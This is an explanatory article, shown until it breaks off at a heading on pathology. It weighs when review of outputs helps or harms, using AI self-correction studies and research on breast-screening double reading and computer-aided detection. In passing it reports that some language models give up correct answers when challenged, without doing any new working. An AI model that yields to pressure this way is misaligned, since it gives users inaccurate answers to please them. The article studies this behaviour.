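# When oversight makes an AI system worse, and how to tell in advance

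## What does it mean for review to make an AI system worse?

Review of AI output means checking what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. The checker can be the same AI model, another model, testing software or a person. These checks often catch mistakes, but a check that can change an output can also turn a correct one into a wrong one. If it does that more often than it fixes an error, the check makes the system worse.

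Medical dictation provides a small example. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that accepts both audio and text, transcribe short recordings. One speaker said "loss of hair", and the model transcribed it correctly. The researchers then gave the draft back without the recording and told the model to correct only likely recognition mistakes and leave anything doubtful alone. The model changed the phrase to "loss of hearing". When given the recording along with the same draft, the model left the phrase unchanged.

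Without the recordings, the check introduced at least one error into 12.8% of the medical drafts that had contained none, compared with 2.3% when it had them. Both figures need some caution because few drafts were free of errors before the check, the count includes minor spelling errors, and the two checks had different instructions as well as different access to the audio. The text-only check also made some useful corrections, such as changing "forxa" to the drug name Forxiga, which the check with the recording did not correct.

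Gemini is a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next and writes by making one prediction after another. Saadat and Nemzer (2026) explain in *Certainty robustness* that when a model is asked a question like "Are you sure?", it takes in its earlier answer as further input and generates again. It doesn't look anything up unless someone has connected it to a tool or a database. The second answer may be better than the first, but it isn't guaranteed to be. An AI *system* is the model plus whatever surrounds it, including review, so review can make the system worse without changing the model.

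### Kinds of review

A review step is any operation that takes an existing output and may approve, reject or change it. The simplest is the self-check, in which the model that wrote the answer also examines it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, use the term intrinsic self-correction for a self-check that uses no new outside information. In one of their transcripts, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was asked how much a man spends on yogurt over 30 days if he eats two a day and they are priced at four for $5. The model correctly calculated $2.50 a day and $75 in total. When prompted to review the answer and find problems with it, the model correctly noted that a pack of four lasts two days, but then multiplied the daily cost by the number of packs (15) instead of the number of days (30) and changed its answer to $37.50.

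A second model can act as the critic instead. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a 2026 technical overview, treats this separately from self-critique because the suggestions come from outside the model that wrote the answer. That independence is less useful if the two models tend to make mistakes on the same items (correlated errors), because the critic will then approve the errors that most need catching.

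Automated tests, by contrast, give a model external evidence, meaning information that the first attempt did not have. A program runs the code that the model has written, or compares its answer with a fixed constraint, and returns a pass, a failure or an error message. A source document can also provide external evidence. Tests are possible only where someone can define success precisely, and the model still has to interpret a failure correctly before it can fix anything. In the dictation case, the check had less information than the first attempt, because the draft came from a recording that the text-only check never received.

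The last kind is human approval, in which a person reads the output and accepts it, sends it back or edits it. The person may know things about the case that the model doesn't. But they may also overrule a correct output, or let a wrong one pass because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

### Verdicts and rewrites

Any of these reviewers can do verdict-only review, which means flagging or scoring an output without changing its wording, or can replace the output with a new version. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) separates the two because they yield different quantities. After a rewrite, one can ask whether the new output is correct, just as one did for the old output. A verdict produces no new output, so one can only ask whether the verdict itself was correct.

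A reviewer's verdict can make an answer worse only through the rule for acting on it. Suppose a reviewer wrongly rejects a correct answer. If the rule is to log the objection, the output doesn't change. If the rule is to send the answer back for another attempt, the verdict and the attempt together form a rewriting step, which can replace the correct answer with a wrong one. If the rule is to withhold the answer, the user gets nothing, which may or may not count as a loss. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) scores missing answers as wrong.

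Zhang's study also shows how much such a rule can hide. In some runs, the model had to reply KEEP or CHANGE, and the rule replaced the original answer only if a conservative reading of the reply called for it. One small open model, OLMo-3-7B, got 533 of 1,319 arithmetic problems right before review and the same 533 right afterward. The model replied KEEP 869 times, and the rule kept the original answer by default in another 432 cases. Reporting "no change in accuracy" for that run would be correct but would reveal very little about the model's ability to check its own work.

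A gate is a rule for deciding whether to review each item at all. A review loop sends the revised output back for another round of review.

### Four outcomes and three rates

When review can change an output, and we can judge that output right or wrong before and after review, it stays right, goes from right to wrong, goes from wrong to right, or stays wrong. The counts below are invented.

| | Right after review | Wrong after review | Total before review |
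|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before review** | 740 (stays right) | 60 (becomes wrong) | 800 |
| **Wrong before review** | 50 (becomes right) | 150 (stays wrong) | 200 |
| **Total after review** | 790 | 210 | 1,000 |

Three rates describe the table. Initial accuracy, *p*, is the share of outputs that are correct before review (800 of 1,000, or 80%). The correction rate, *c*, is the share of initially wrong outputs that review corrects (50 of 200, or 25%). The damage rate, *d*, is the share of initially correct outputs that review makes wrong (60 of 800, or 7.5%). Zhang calls the last two "recovery rate" and "harm rate", and Reitich calls them "correction" and "corruption".

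This imaginary reviewer corrects a quarter of the wrong answers and spoils fewer than one in thirteen of the correct ones. Accuracy still falls from 80% to 79%, because there were four times as many correct answers to spoil as wrong ones to correct. If *c* and *d* stay the same, the review step does net harm whenever the initial accuracy is above a certain level, called the break-even accuracy.

The denominators are easy to get wrong. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, give all four outcomes for five models or model families, but as percentages of all items. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, the model DeepSeek V3.1 went from right to wrong on 8.5% of items. That looks mild until one sees that it had only 13.5% right to start with, so the damage rate was 63%. Its accuracy still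 rose, to 20%, since it had so many wrong answers available to repair. (At that level some of the right answers it abandoned were probably lucky guesses.)

One common but less informative summary is the net change in accuracy, which doesn't show how many answers changed in each direction. When Saadat and Nemzer asked "Are you sure?" after each of 200 reasoning and mathematics questions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 131 right answers to 132, because ten answers became right and nine became wrong. On the same questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained six right answers and lost 72. Another common summary is the flip rate, the share of answers that a model changes under challenge. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, object that it counts corrections and capitulations alike. In their tests of eleven frontier models, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while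 another gave up correct answers without writing out any working.

Models from late 2026 still both correct wrong answers and spoil right ones when they review their work. *SIRIS* (2026) is a test in which a model chooses a design for a computer system using evidence from a flawed simulator, then gets one turn to review its choice. Over 174 choices, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 and spoiled 10. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and spoiled 15, so nearly half of its changes that affected correctness were for the worse. The review turn also let the models open files they had skipped the first time, so some of the corrections may be due more to new reading than to reconsideration.

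Filling in a table like the one above requires what Reitich calls a paired audit, which scores the same items before and after review by the same yes-or-no rule. The rule can be whether an answer passes a set of tests or meets a fixed requirement, so there need not be a single correct answer. Reitich also warns against treating the resulting rates as traits of a model. They apply only to a specific review step, with its instructions and inputs, on a specific population of tasks.

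### What medicine adds

Doctors counted the effects of second looks long before language models existed, and their terms also apply to AI review. A test result is positive when it indicates disease. The WHO Regional Office for Europe's *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022) defines sensitivity as a test's ability to identify people with cancer as positive, and specificity as its ability to identify people without cancer as negative. A false positive is an abnormal result in someone without the disease, and a false negative is a normal result in someone who has it.

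In the breast screening practice that *Screening mammography* describes, sensitivity was 72.0% and specificity was 97.6%. For every 1,000 women screened, there were 24 false positives, and three women were diagnosed with cancer in the interval after a clear result. Although specificity was high, false positives outnumbered the cancers found by roughly three to one because nearly all the women were healthy.

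A reviewer of AI output looks for errors, so its sensitivity is the share of wrong outputs it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct outputs it lets through. If review changes only flagged outputs, the correction rate cannot exceed the sensitivity. It will usually be lower, because a reviewer can spot an error without knowing the right answer. Likewise, the damage rate cannot exceed the share of correct outputs flagged by mistake.

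In screening, recall means calling a patient back for further tests. The word has that meaning throughout, not its machine-learning meaning of sensitivity. Some of the women recalled turn out to have cancer, and others are reassured that they do not. An unneeded test can lead to a chain of further tests and treatments, called a diagnostic cascade. In double reading, two clinicians interpret the same image, generally without conferring. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) point out that recalling every woman whose image either reader finds suspicious necessarily lowers specificity. Many programmes therefore settle disagreements by discussion between the two readers or by arbitration by a third reader.

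Medicine is a useful comparison partly because second readings are routine there, and partly because later evidence often shows who was right. Double reading is standard in the Dutch national breast screening programme, and *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 consecutive examinations. The researchers collected the scans, biopsies and surgery reports of recalled women for about two years, and traced 162 interval cancers, those that appear between one screening round and the next. Few users of a language model get a comparable check on the answers they accepted.

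Follow-up does not always show whether a radiologist missed a cancer. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* notes that some interval cancers are new and left no sign on the earlier image. Reviewers who go back to the old mammograms knowing that cancer followed reportedly find it visible in 20–25% of cases, according to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*. The parallel with AI is also limited, because a second radiologist often reads without seeing the first opinion, whereas a model asked to check an answer has that answer in its input.

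### The scope of "worse"

In terms of accuracy, review makes a system worse when fewer of its outputs are correct after review than before, judged on the same items by the same rule. This count treats all errors as equal, but an erroneous "loss of hearing" in a patient's record could do more harm than correcting several misspellings does good. Zhang includes a weight for how much one harmful change counts against one recovery, but leaves it at one in the experiments. Anyone applying such figures to a clinic or a court would have to choose a weight, and that choice could reverse the conclusion.

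Delay, expense and blurred accountability are separate harms, because a review step can cause all of them without changing a single answer. Even when review improves accuracy, these harms can outweigh the improvement. Review can also be worthwhile without improving the outputs it examines. The British screening service re-examines the old mammograms of women whose cancers appeared after a clear result. This comes too late to change the original reading, but *Breast screening reporting classification and monitoring of interval cancers* describes it as valuable because it teaches mammogram readers to detect small cancers. Likewise, a hospital might want a named doctor to be accountable for a letter that a model drafted, even if the doctor's edits did not, on balance, make it more accurate.

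## Why can the same review help a weak system and harm a strong one?

When a system is strong, a reviewer has few wrong answers to fix and many correct ones to spoil. A reviewer can therefore make a weak system more accurate and a strong one less accurate, even if it fixes and spoils answers at the same rates for both. The size of each effect depends on initial accuracy (*p*), the correction rate (*c*) and the damage rate (*d*).

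### The accounting identity

Before review, a share *p* of the outputs is correct and the remaining 1 − *p* is wrong. Review fixes a share *c* of the wrong ones, which adds (1 − *p*)*c* to accuracy. It spoils a share *d* of the correct ones, which takes away *pd*. Outputs that stay right or stay wrong make no difference, so:

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*c* − *pd*

For the invented table above, that is a gain of 5 points minus a loss of 6.

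Reitich calls this an exact accounting identity, not an empirical model. The first term is the share of all outputs that the review corrected, and the second is the share that it spoiled. The equation holds for any paired sample, as long as the rates come from that sample. If every output was right before the review, the correction rate is undefined and the first term is zero. The equation can be wrong only when someone uses the rates to predict what will happen to other outputs.

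*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an earlier version, which uses the share of correct answers that remain correct after review, 1 − *d*, instead of the damage rate. Zhang calls the influence of initial accuracy on the result a "base-rate effect".

### Break-even accuracy

Review improves accuracy when (1 − *p*)*c* is larger than *pd*. Setting the two equal gives *c* = *p*(*c* + *d*), so the break-even accuracy is *c*/(*c* + *d*).

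Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of correct ones. The break-even accuracy is then 0.40/0.45, or about 0.89. The table shows the effect of those rates on 10,000 outputs from systems of different strength.

| Initial accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,200 of 3,000 | 350 of 7,000 | +8.5 points |
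| 80% | 800 of 2,000 | 400 of 8,000 | +4.0 points |
| 90% | 400 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | −0.5 points |
| 95% | 200 of 500 | 475 of 9,500 | −2.75 points |

In every row, the reviewer is eight times as likely to fix a given wrong answer as to spoil a given correct one. That sounds like a good reviewer, and at 70% it is. At 95%, however, there are nineteen correct answers for every wrong one, and a ratio of eight to one isn't enough. (If a model revises its answers again and again at fixed rates, its accuracy moves toward this same break-even figure, according to *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025).)

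Review of a system with 95% initial accuracy breaks even when the correction rate is nineteen times the damage rate. A reviewer that spoils 5% of correct answers would have to fix 95% of the wrong ones. Even a reviewer that fixes every wrong answer lowers accuracy if its damage rate is above 1/19, or about 5.3%. At 99% initial accuracy, the limit is 1/99, or about 1%.

Reitich's reanalysis of an experiment by Huang and colleagues shows how few errors a strong model leaves for a review to fix. GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 arithmetic problems correctly, but only 183 after reviewing its own answers. Since only nine answers were wrong at the start, the review must have spoiled between eight and seventeen correct ones. The published totals are too coarse to determine the exact number. Even if the model had fixed all nine errors, spoiling ten correct answers would have lowered its accuracy.

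In breast screening, the same imbalance makes false positives outnumber the cancers found. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* considers a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. When half the people tested have the disease, 82% of positive results are correct, but when 5% have it, only 19% are. A reviewer with the same sensitivity and specificity, checking 1,000 outputs from a system that is 95% accurate, would flag 45 of the 50 wrong outputs and 190 of the 950 correct ones. Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that a psychological test is worth using only if it yields more correct decisions than the base rates alone would.

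### Models on either side of the line

Yang and colleagues had language models answer GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and then asked them each question again. The accuracy of Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta, rose from 71.0% to 78.1%, while that of OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4 Turbo fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. GPT-4 Turbo changed a smaller share of its correct answers to wrong ones, 3.2% against Llama's 8.3%, but it also fixed a smaller share of its errors, 23.9% against 44.9%.

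Swapping the two models' rates in the identity suggests that initial accuracy, rather than the lower correction rate, determines whether review helps or harms here. With GPT-4 Turbo's rates, a model that starts at 71.0% would still gain 4.7 points, and with Llama's rates, one that starts at 93.6% would still lose 4.9.

A strong model can still gain from review if it rarely changes correct answers to wrong ones. In the same experiment, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B started at 95.7% accuracy and fixed only 7.5% of its errors. But it changed just 0.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy rose to 95.9%.

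In Zhang's results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, one model lost accuracy after review even though it fixed a larger share of its errors than another model that gained. The first, Llama-3.1-70B, is much like the worked example. It had 89% of its answers right before review, then fixed 35.0% of the wrong ones and spoiled 5.4% of the correct ones. Its break-even accuracy was therefore about 87%, slightly below where it started, and it lost 1.1 points. Olmo-3.1-32B, another open model, fixed only 20.7% of its errors but spoiled just 1.4% of its correct answers, so its break-even accuracy was about 94%. It started at 86% and gained 1.7 points.

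More recent models can tolerate even less damage. In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng independently derived the break-even rule and tested it on repeated self-correction in mathematics and general reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy rose by 0.6 points, while GPT-5's fell. Every model that avoided a loss had a damage rate below 0.5%. At an initial accuracy of 97%, offsetting even a 0.5% damage rate takes a correction rate of 16%.

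Review does not always favor the weaker system. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, Stav and colleagues found that review lowered the accuracy of their weakest model, Mistral Large, from 27.75% to 26.5% and raised that of their strongest, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, from 84% to 85.1%. Mistral fixed about 12% of its wrong answers and spoiled 35% of its correct ones, which gives a break-even accuracy of 25%. Gemini fixed 25% and spoiled 3.5%, for a break-even accuracy of 88%. Review lowers accuracy when a model starts above its break-even point, as Mistral did, and raises it when the model starts below, as Gemini did. Both changes were small, and Gemini's gain was not statistically significant, but the example shows why initial accuracy alone cannot determine whether review helps when these rates differ between models.

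### When the stakes are unequal

The calculation so far assumes that one spoiled answer cancels one corrected answer. If a spoiled answer does λ (lambda) times as much harm as a corrected one does good, the net benefit is (1 − *p*)*c* − λ*pd*, and the break-even accuracy becomes *c*/(*c* + λ*d*). With the rates from the worked example and λ = 3, the break-even accuracy is 0.40/0.55, or about 0.73.

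At an initial accuracy of 80%, the reviewer in the table corrects 800 answers and spoils 400, which raises accuracy by four points. But with λ = 3, the 400 spoiled answers count as much as 1,200 corrections, so the review does more harm than good. Such a weight might be reasonable if people check reviewed answers less carefully than unreviewed ones, because they would then be more likely to miss a new error.

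The weight can also be less than one. Suppose a system that screens prescriptions for dangerous drug interactions is right 99% of the time. All its errors are missed interactions, and whenever review spoils a correct output, it adds a needless warning to a safe prescription. With the same rates as before, review of 10,000 prescriptions would catch 40 of the 100 missed interactions and add 495 needless warnings, lowering accuracy by about 4.6 points. But if missing an interaction is 49 times as bad as a needless warning, catching 40 offsets the harm of 1,960 needless warnings, far more than the 495 added, so the review is well worth having. Its break-even accuracy rises to about 99.7%.

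Researchers who evaluate medical tests derive such ratios from the level of risk at which someone would accept a treatment or procedure. *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* gives the example of a panel that recommends aggressive treatment for heart attack patients whose risk of dying within 30 days is above 2%. At exactly 2% the panel has no preference, so it must think that a 2% chance of treating someone who needs it balances a 98% chance of treating someone who doesn't. That makes the benefit to a patient who needs treatment 49 times the harm to one who doesn't. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* applies the same reasoning to a man who would accept a biopsy once his risk of prostate cancer reached 20%. He regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

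The people who depend on an AI system could answer a similar question: how high would the probability of an error have to be before you wanted the output changed? If a change would always fix a wrong output and always spoil a correct one, an answer of 75% corresponds to λ = 3, and an answer of 20% to λ = 1/4. A threshold of 5%, which *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* uses as its example, corresponds to λ = 1/19, meaning that fixing a wrong output matters 19 times as much as spoiling a correct one. At an initial accuracy of 95%, correct outputs outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, which exactly offsets those stakes, so review is worthwhile whenever *c* is larger than *d*.

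A single weight works only if the errors that review introduces are mild. In the prescription example, suppose one in ten of the 495 spoiled outputs recommended a dangerous substitute drug instead of adding a needless warning. Review would then create about 50 grave errors while removing 40. When errors vary this much in severity, counting corrections and damage separately at each level is safer than relying on one average weight.

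### Why old rates may not fit a new model

The rates at which a model fixes wrong answers and spoils correct ones are not traits of the model, as Reitich warns, so changing the instruction alone can reverse the result. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama3-8B the BoolQ questions again, it fixed 29.8% of its wrong answers and spoiled 14.0% of its correct ones, and accuracy rose by 2.5 points. When they prompted it to look for errors, it fixed 62.3% and spoiled 45.4%. Given the same initial accuracy, which was also 62.3%, those rates imply a fall of nearly five points.

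The effect of review also depends on the task. When Stav and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 review solutions to logic puzzles, which are easy to check against the stated conditions, it kept all its correct answers. On the BBEH multiple-choice questions, it changed 38% of its correct answers to wrong ones, although the researchers also added a separate critique step there.

Improving the model under review changes the mix of errors that the reviewer sees. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models judge other models' solutions without rewriting them. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems that every solver sometimes got wrong, so the drop isn't simply due to the stronger model failing on harder problems.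 In the paper's examples, weak models made surface errors such as contradicting themselves, while strong models built an early mistake into a consistent argument. The judges also became slightly better at recognizing correct solutions as the solver improved.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) similarly suggests that stronger models fix a smaller share of their own errors because those errors are "deeper", such as misreading the problem, and harder to repair than slips in arithmetic. On a harder subset of GSM8K, a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy fixed 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, fixed 26.8%. The evidence is thin, since DeepSeek made only 30 errors and the models themselves classified the types of mistake. The study also tested self-review only on wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how often review damages correct ones, which we would need to calculate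 a break-even accuracy.

Medical researchers call this kind of shift the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes a model in which a test's sensitivity falls and its specificity rises as the disease becomes rarer. If AI review behaves similarly, both the correction rate and the damage rate would fall as the system improves, and break-even accuracy could rise or fall. Suppose that in the worked example the correction rate falls from 40% to 10% as the system improves to 95% accuracy. If the damage rate stays at 5%, review lowers accuracy by 4.25 percentage points, rather than the 2.75 calculated from the old rates. If the damage rate falls to 0.5%, review roughly breaks even.

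The forecast can also be too pessimistic. Yang and colleagues tested a larger model from the same family, Llama3-70B, which started at 90.7% on GSM8K. Applying the small model's rates to that starting point predicts a loss of 3.4 points. But the larger model fixed slightly more of its errors (48.1%) and spoiled far fewer of its correct answers (2.7%), so its accuracy rose by two points. The only way to find this out was to run a new trial on the larger model's own outputs.

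## When does a second reader improve a medical diagnosis, and when does it add harm?

In breast screening, a second reader usually finds some cancers that the first missed and also recalls more healthy women. The balance between this benefit and harm depends on how skilled the readers are, whether the second knows what the first decided, and what the programme does when they disagree.

### Counting what the second reader adds

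In the Dutch programme that Coolen and colleagues studied, two radiologists from a team of 13 read each of the 99,013 mammograms without seeing each other's opinion. If either reader wanted to recall a woman, the programme recalled her. The first reader alone would have recalled 2,928 women, 616 of whom had cancer. The second reader added 612 recalls and found 82 more cancers.

The other 530 added recalls were false alarms, about 6.5 for each extra cancer. The first reader raised only 3.8 false alarms per cancer (2,312 for 616). This difference is expected, because two readers tend to agree on the obvious abnormalities, which leaves the doubtful ones for the second reader to add. The paper's abstract gives the first reader's false alarms as 24.4 per 1,000 women, but the counts in its tables give 23.4. Using the abstract's figure would lower the second reader's false alarms to about five per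 extra cancer.

By accuracy alone, this second reading made the programme slightly worse. Screening and follow-up found 866 cancers, so the first reader was right about 96,451 women, or 97.4%. The second reader corrected 82 errors but made 530 correct decisions wrong, lowering accuracy to 97.0%. The second reading still does more good than harm if catching one cancer is worth more than avoiding 6.5 false alarms.

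The false alarms are hard to weigh against the cancers because both vary in seriousness. Of the 612 women the second reader added, 422 needed only further imaging and 190 had a biopsy. Of the 82 cancers, 21 were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, and 36 were invasive cancers of the lowest grade. Finding these early may save lives, but some might never have caused trouble. Coolen and colleagues considered the extra false alarms acceptable and favored double reading.

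An earlier study from the southern Netherlands found fewer extra false alarms for each extra cancer detected. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, followed eight radiologists who worked in 28 pairs and read 106,093 film mammograms. A single reader would have referred 1,315 women for further tests and found 492 cancers. Two readers who discussed their disagreements would have referred 1,448 and found 528. The second reader therefore added 97 false alarms and 36 detected cancers, or about 2.7 false alarms per cancer. These radiologists referred far fewer women to begin with (1.2% for a single reader, against 3.0% in the later study), which probably explains part of the difference.

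### What to do when readers disagree

If a woman is recalled whenever either reader recommends it, screening catches every cancer that at least one of them spots, but it also keeps every false alarm. Requiring both readers to agree removes the false alarms that only one of them raises, but it also misses the cancers that only one of them spots. If the readers discuss the case to reach a consensus, the result depends on who persuades whom.

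The table compares rules that need no discussion between readers, including arbitration by a third reader. It uses invented numbers and assumes that each reader finds 70% of cancers, recalls 3% of healthy women and makes mistakes independently of the others.

| Rule | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 70% | 3.0% |
| Recall if either reader says so | 91% | 5.9% |
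| Recall only if both say so | 49% | 0.1% |
| Third reader settles disagreements | 78% | 0.3% |

Arbitration looks best here because it improves on the single reader in both columns. Real pairs of readers gain less, because they tend to misread the same images. In Coolen and colleagues' data, the first reader found 71% of the cancers that were eventually diagnosed. An equally good second reader with independent errors would have found about 71% of the remaining 250, but the actual second reader found 33%. Some of the 250 had probably left no visible sign. The overlap in errors also limited the harm. The second reader recalled only 0.55% of the healthy women the first had cleared, whereas an independent reader with the first one's false-alarm rate would have recalled about 2.4%.

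Consensus discussions between the radiologists made little difference in Duijm and colleagues' study. Referring every woman whom either radiologist had marked would have meant 25 more referrals, detecting two more cancers and giving 23 more women a false alarm. One reason the discussions changed so little is that the programme still referred a woman if just one radiologist thought it necessary afterwards.

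### Hiding the first decision

Blinding means the second reader doesn't see the first reader's decision. Without blinding, the second reader may agree only because a colleague has already committed to an answer. Radiologists call it an alliterative error when the second reader repeats the first reader's mistake in this way.

Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared second readers who could see the first reader's opinion with those who could not, using the records of 1,119,191 women at 43 English screening centres. Every centre sent disagreements to arbitration, but centres differed in whether they hid the first opinion. When they did, the screening software showed only the word "Entered" in its place. About a third of the women had a blinded second reader.

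When the first reader recalled a woman attending her first screening, a blinded second reader also recalled her 69.8% of the time, compared with 74.7% for a second reader who could see the first decision. When the first reader did not recall the woman, the second reader's recall rate was almost the same with blinding (2.33%) as without it (2.32%). Second readers therefore seem to have copied some decisions to recall, but not decisions to clear.

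When a second reader copies the first reader's decision to recall a woman, there is no disagreement to trigger arbitration, in which a third reader or a group would have looked at the image and might have cleared her. The recall goes ahead with the apparent support of two people. Centres with blinded second readers recalled 3.96% of women after arbitration, against 4.16% at other centres. Among the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer at the blinded centres, against 20.6% at the others. The blinded centres raised about two fewer false alarms per 1,000 women screened, with no clear difference in the number of cancers found.

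Cooper and colleagues could not show that blinding caused the improvement, since nobody had assigned centres to it at random. *First* readers also recalled fewer women at blinded centres (5.09% against 5.35%), although they had no earlier decision to copy. First readers at the other centres may have behaved differently because they knew a colleague would see their decision, or the blinded centres may have had better readers or different patients. Copying at the measured rate would cause roughly two or three women per 1,000 to skip arbitration, so it could account for the whole difference in false alarms only if arbiters would have cleared most of them. However, the researchers found a similar reduction in recalls at six centres that used both methods.

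Blinding has a different effect where there is no arbitration. Cooper and colleagues summarize a Dutch comparison by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, whose programme recalled every woman the readers disagreed about. Klompenhouwer's team later had a third reader judge those disagreements retrospectively to estimate the effect arbitration would have had.

| | Women recalled | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
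| Blinded, all disagreements recalled | 3.3% | 83.1% |
| Not blinded, all disagreements recalled | 2.9% | 75.5% |
| Blinded, with arbitration | 2.2% | 76.0% |
| Not blinded, with arbitration | 2.3% | 72.7% |

Blinded readers disagree more often. Recalling every woman whose readers disagree finds more cancers but raises more false alarms. Sending these cases to a third reader avoids many of the false alarms but misses some of the cancers. In this comparison, arbitration cut recalls by a third among women with blinded readers and lowered sensitivity by seven percentage points. The third readers knew that their decisions would not affect a patient, so arbitration in practice might have different results.

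A second reader's deference also depends on who the first reader was. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 cases from a Scottish service in which second readers did not see the first opinion at the start but could choose to look at it. They agreed more often with colleagues who had more experience than they did, and less often with those who had less. Pairs that agreed more did not find significantly fewer cancers, but the study did not count cancers that appeared between screenings, so it could have missed some of the harm. It also had no record of when second readers had looked at the first opinion.

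### Computer-aided detection as a second reader

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to look at again. It was meant to give a single radiologist some of the benefit of double reading. US regulators approved it in 1998, and in 2002 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began paying extra when it was used. By 2008, radiologists used CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare.

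*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared mammograms that 271 US radiologists read from 2003 to 2009, about 496,000 with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 130,000 without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations with or without CAD, although slightly more of the cancers found with CAD were ductal carcinoma in situ.

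Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without computer-aided detection (CAD), sensitivity was clearly lower with it (83.3%) than without it (89.6%). Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis and radiologists may have used CAD for harder cases. But since the comparison covers the same radiologists, weaker radiologists using CAD can't be the only reason it looked bad.

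Earlier studies had been more encouraging. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003) gave 19 Italian radiologists 120 mammograms that screening had passed as clear, including 31 from women who developed cancer within two years. The radiologists read the mammograms once unaided and again one or two weeks later with CAD printouts. With CAD, they spotted the disease in 42.1% of readings of the cancer cases, up from 32.2%, and recalled healthy women in 23.9% of readings, up from 16.9%.

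However, the researchers scored the test as if CAD could only add recalls. If a radiologist first suspected cancer and then dropped the suspicion in the CAD session, the researchers still counted the cancer as found. They reasoned that radiologists were supposed to use CAD only to add recalls, but not all of them did. In 304 readings of cancers that CAD had left unmarked, radiologists reported a suspicion 77 times when unaided and 31 times with the printouts. In the terms used for AI review, the study measured the correction rate for missed cancers but assumed a damage rate of zero.

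Counting those 46 lost detections would have reduced the gain from 58 readings to 12 at most. The losses more likely came from some radiologists treating the absence of a mark as reassurance than from chance. Radiologists contradict themselves from one session to the next, but chance alone would have produced new suspicions as well as lost ones.

CAD also caused trouble by making so many marks. In the Italian test, it marked an average of 2.8 spots per case and put at least one mark on 73 of the 89 healthy women's mammograms. Lehman and colleagues work through the most optimistic claim for CAD, that it raises sensitivity by 20%. Among 1,000 women, that would mean finding about one more cancer, while the software made between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who acted on one false mark in a hundred would order 20 to 40 needless examinations for that one cancer. To avoid this, radiologists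 have to dismiss nearly every mark, and they can easily dismiss the one that shows a real cancer. Someone checking an AI-written report with a tool that flags several passages on every page would have much the same problem.

*Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* (Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker, 2019) describes a small US study in which five radiologists read 267 cases. Reviewing the CAD marks added 23 seconds, or 19%, to the average reading and changed the radiologist's conclusion in only five cases. Reviews of CAD's accuracy have reached different conclusions. Masud and colleagues cite one in which most studies found higher sensitivity when a single reader used CAD, while Lehman and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis of ten studies that found more recalls and no significant gain in cancers detected. Lehman and colleagues attribute much of the early optimism to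 laboratory tests, which measured whether the software could mark known cancers, not whether a busy radiologist would act on the marks. CAD's record does not show how useful newer software is, such as systems that determine how many people should read each mammogram.

### Second opinions in pathology

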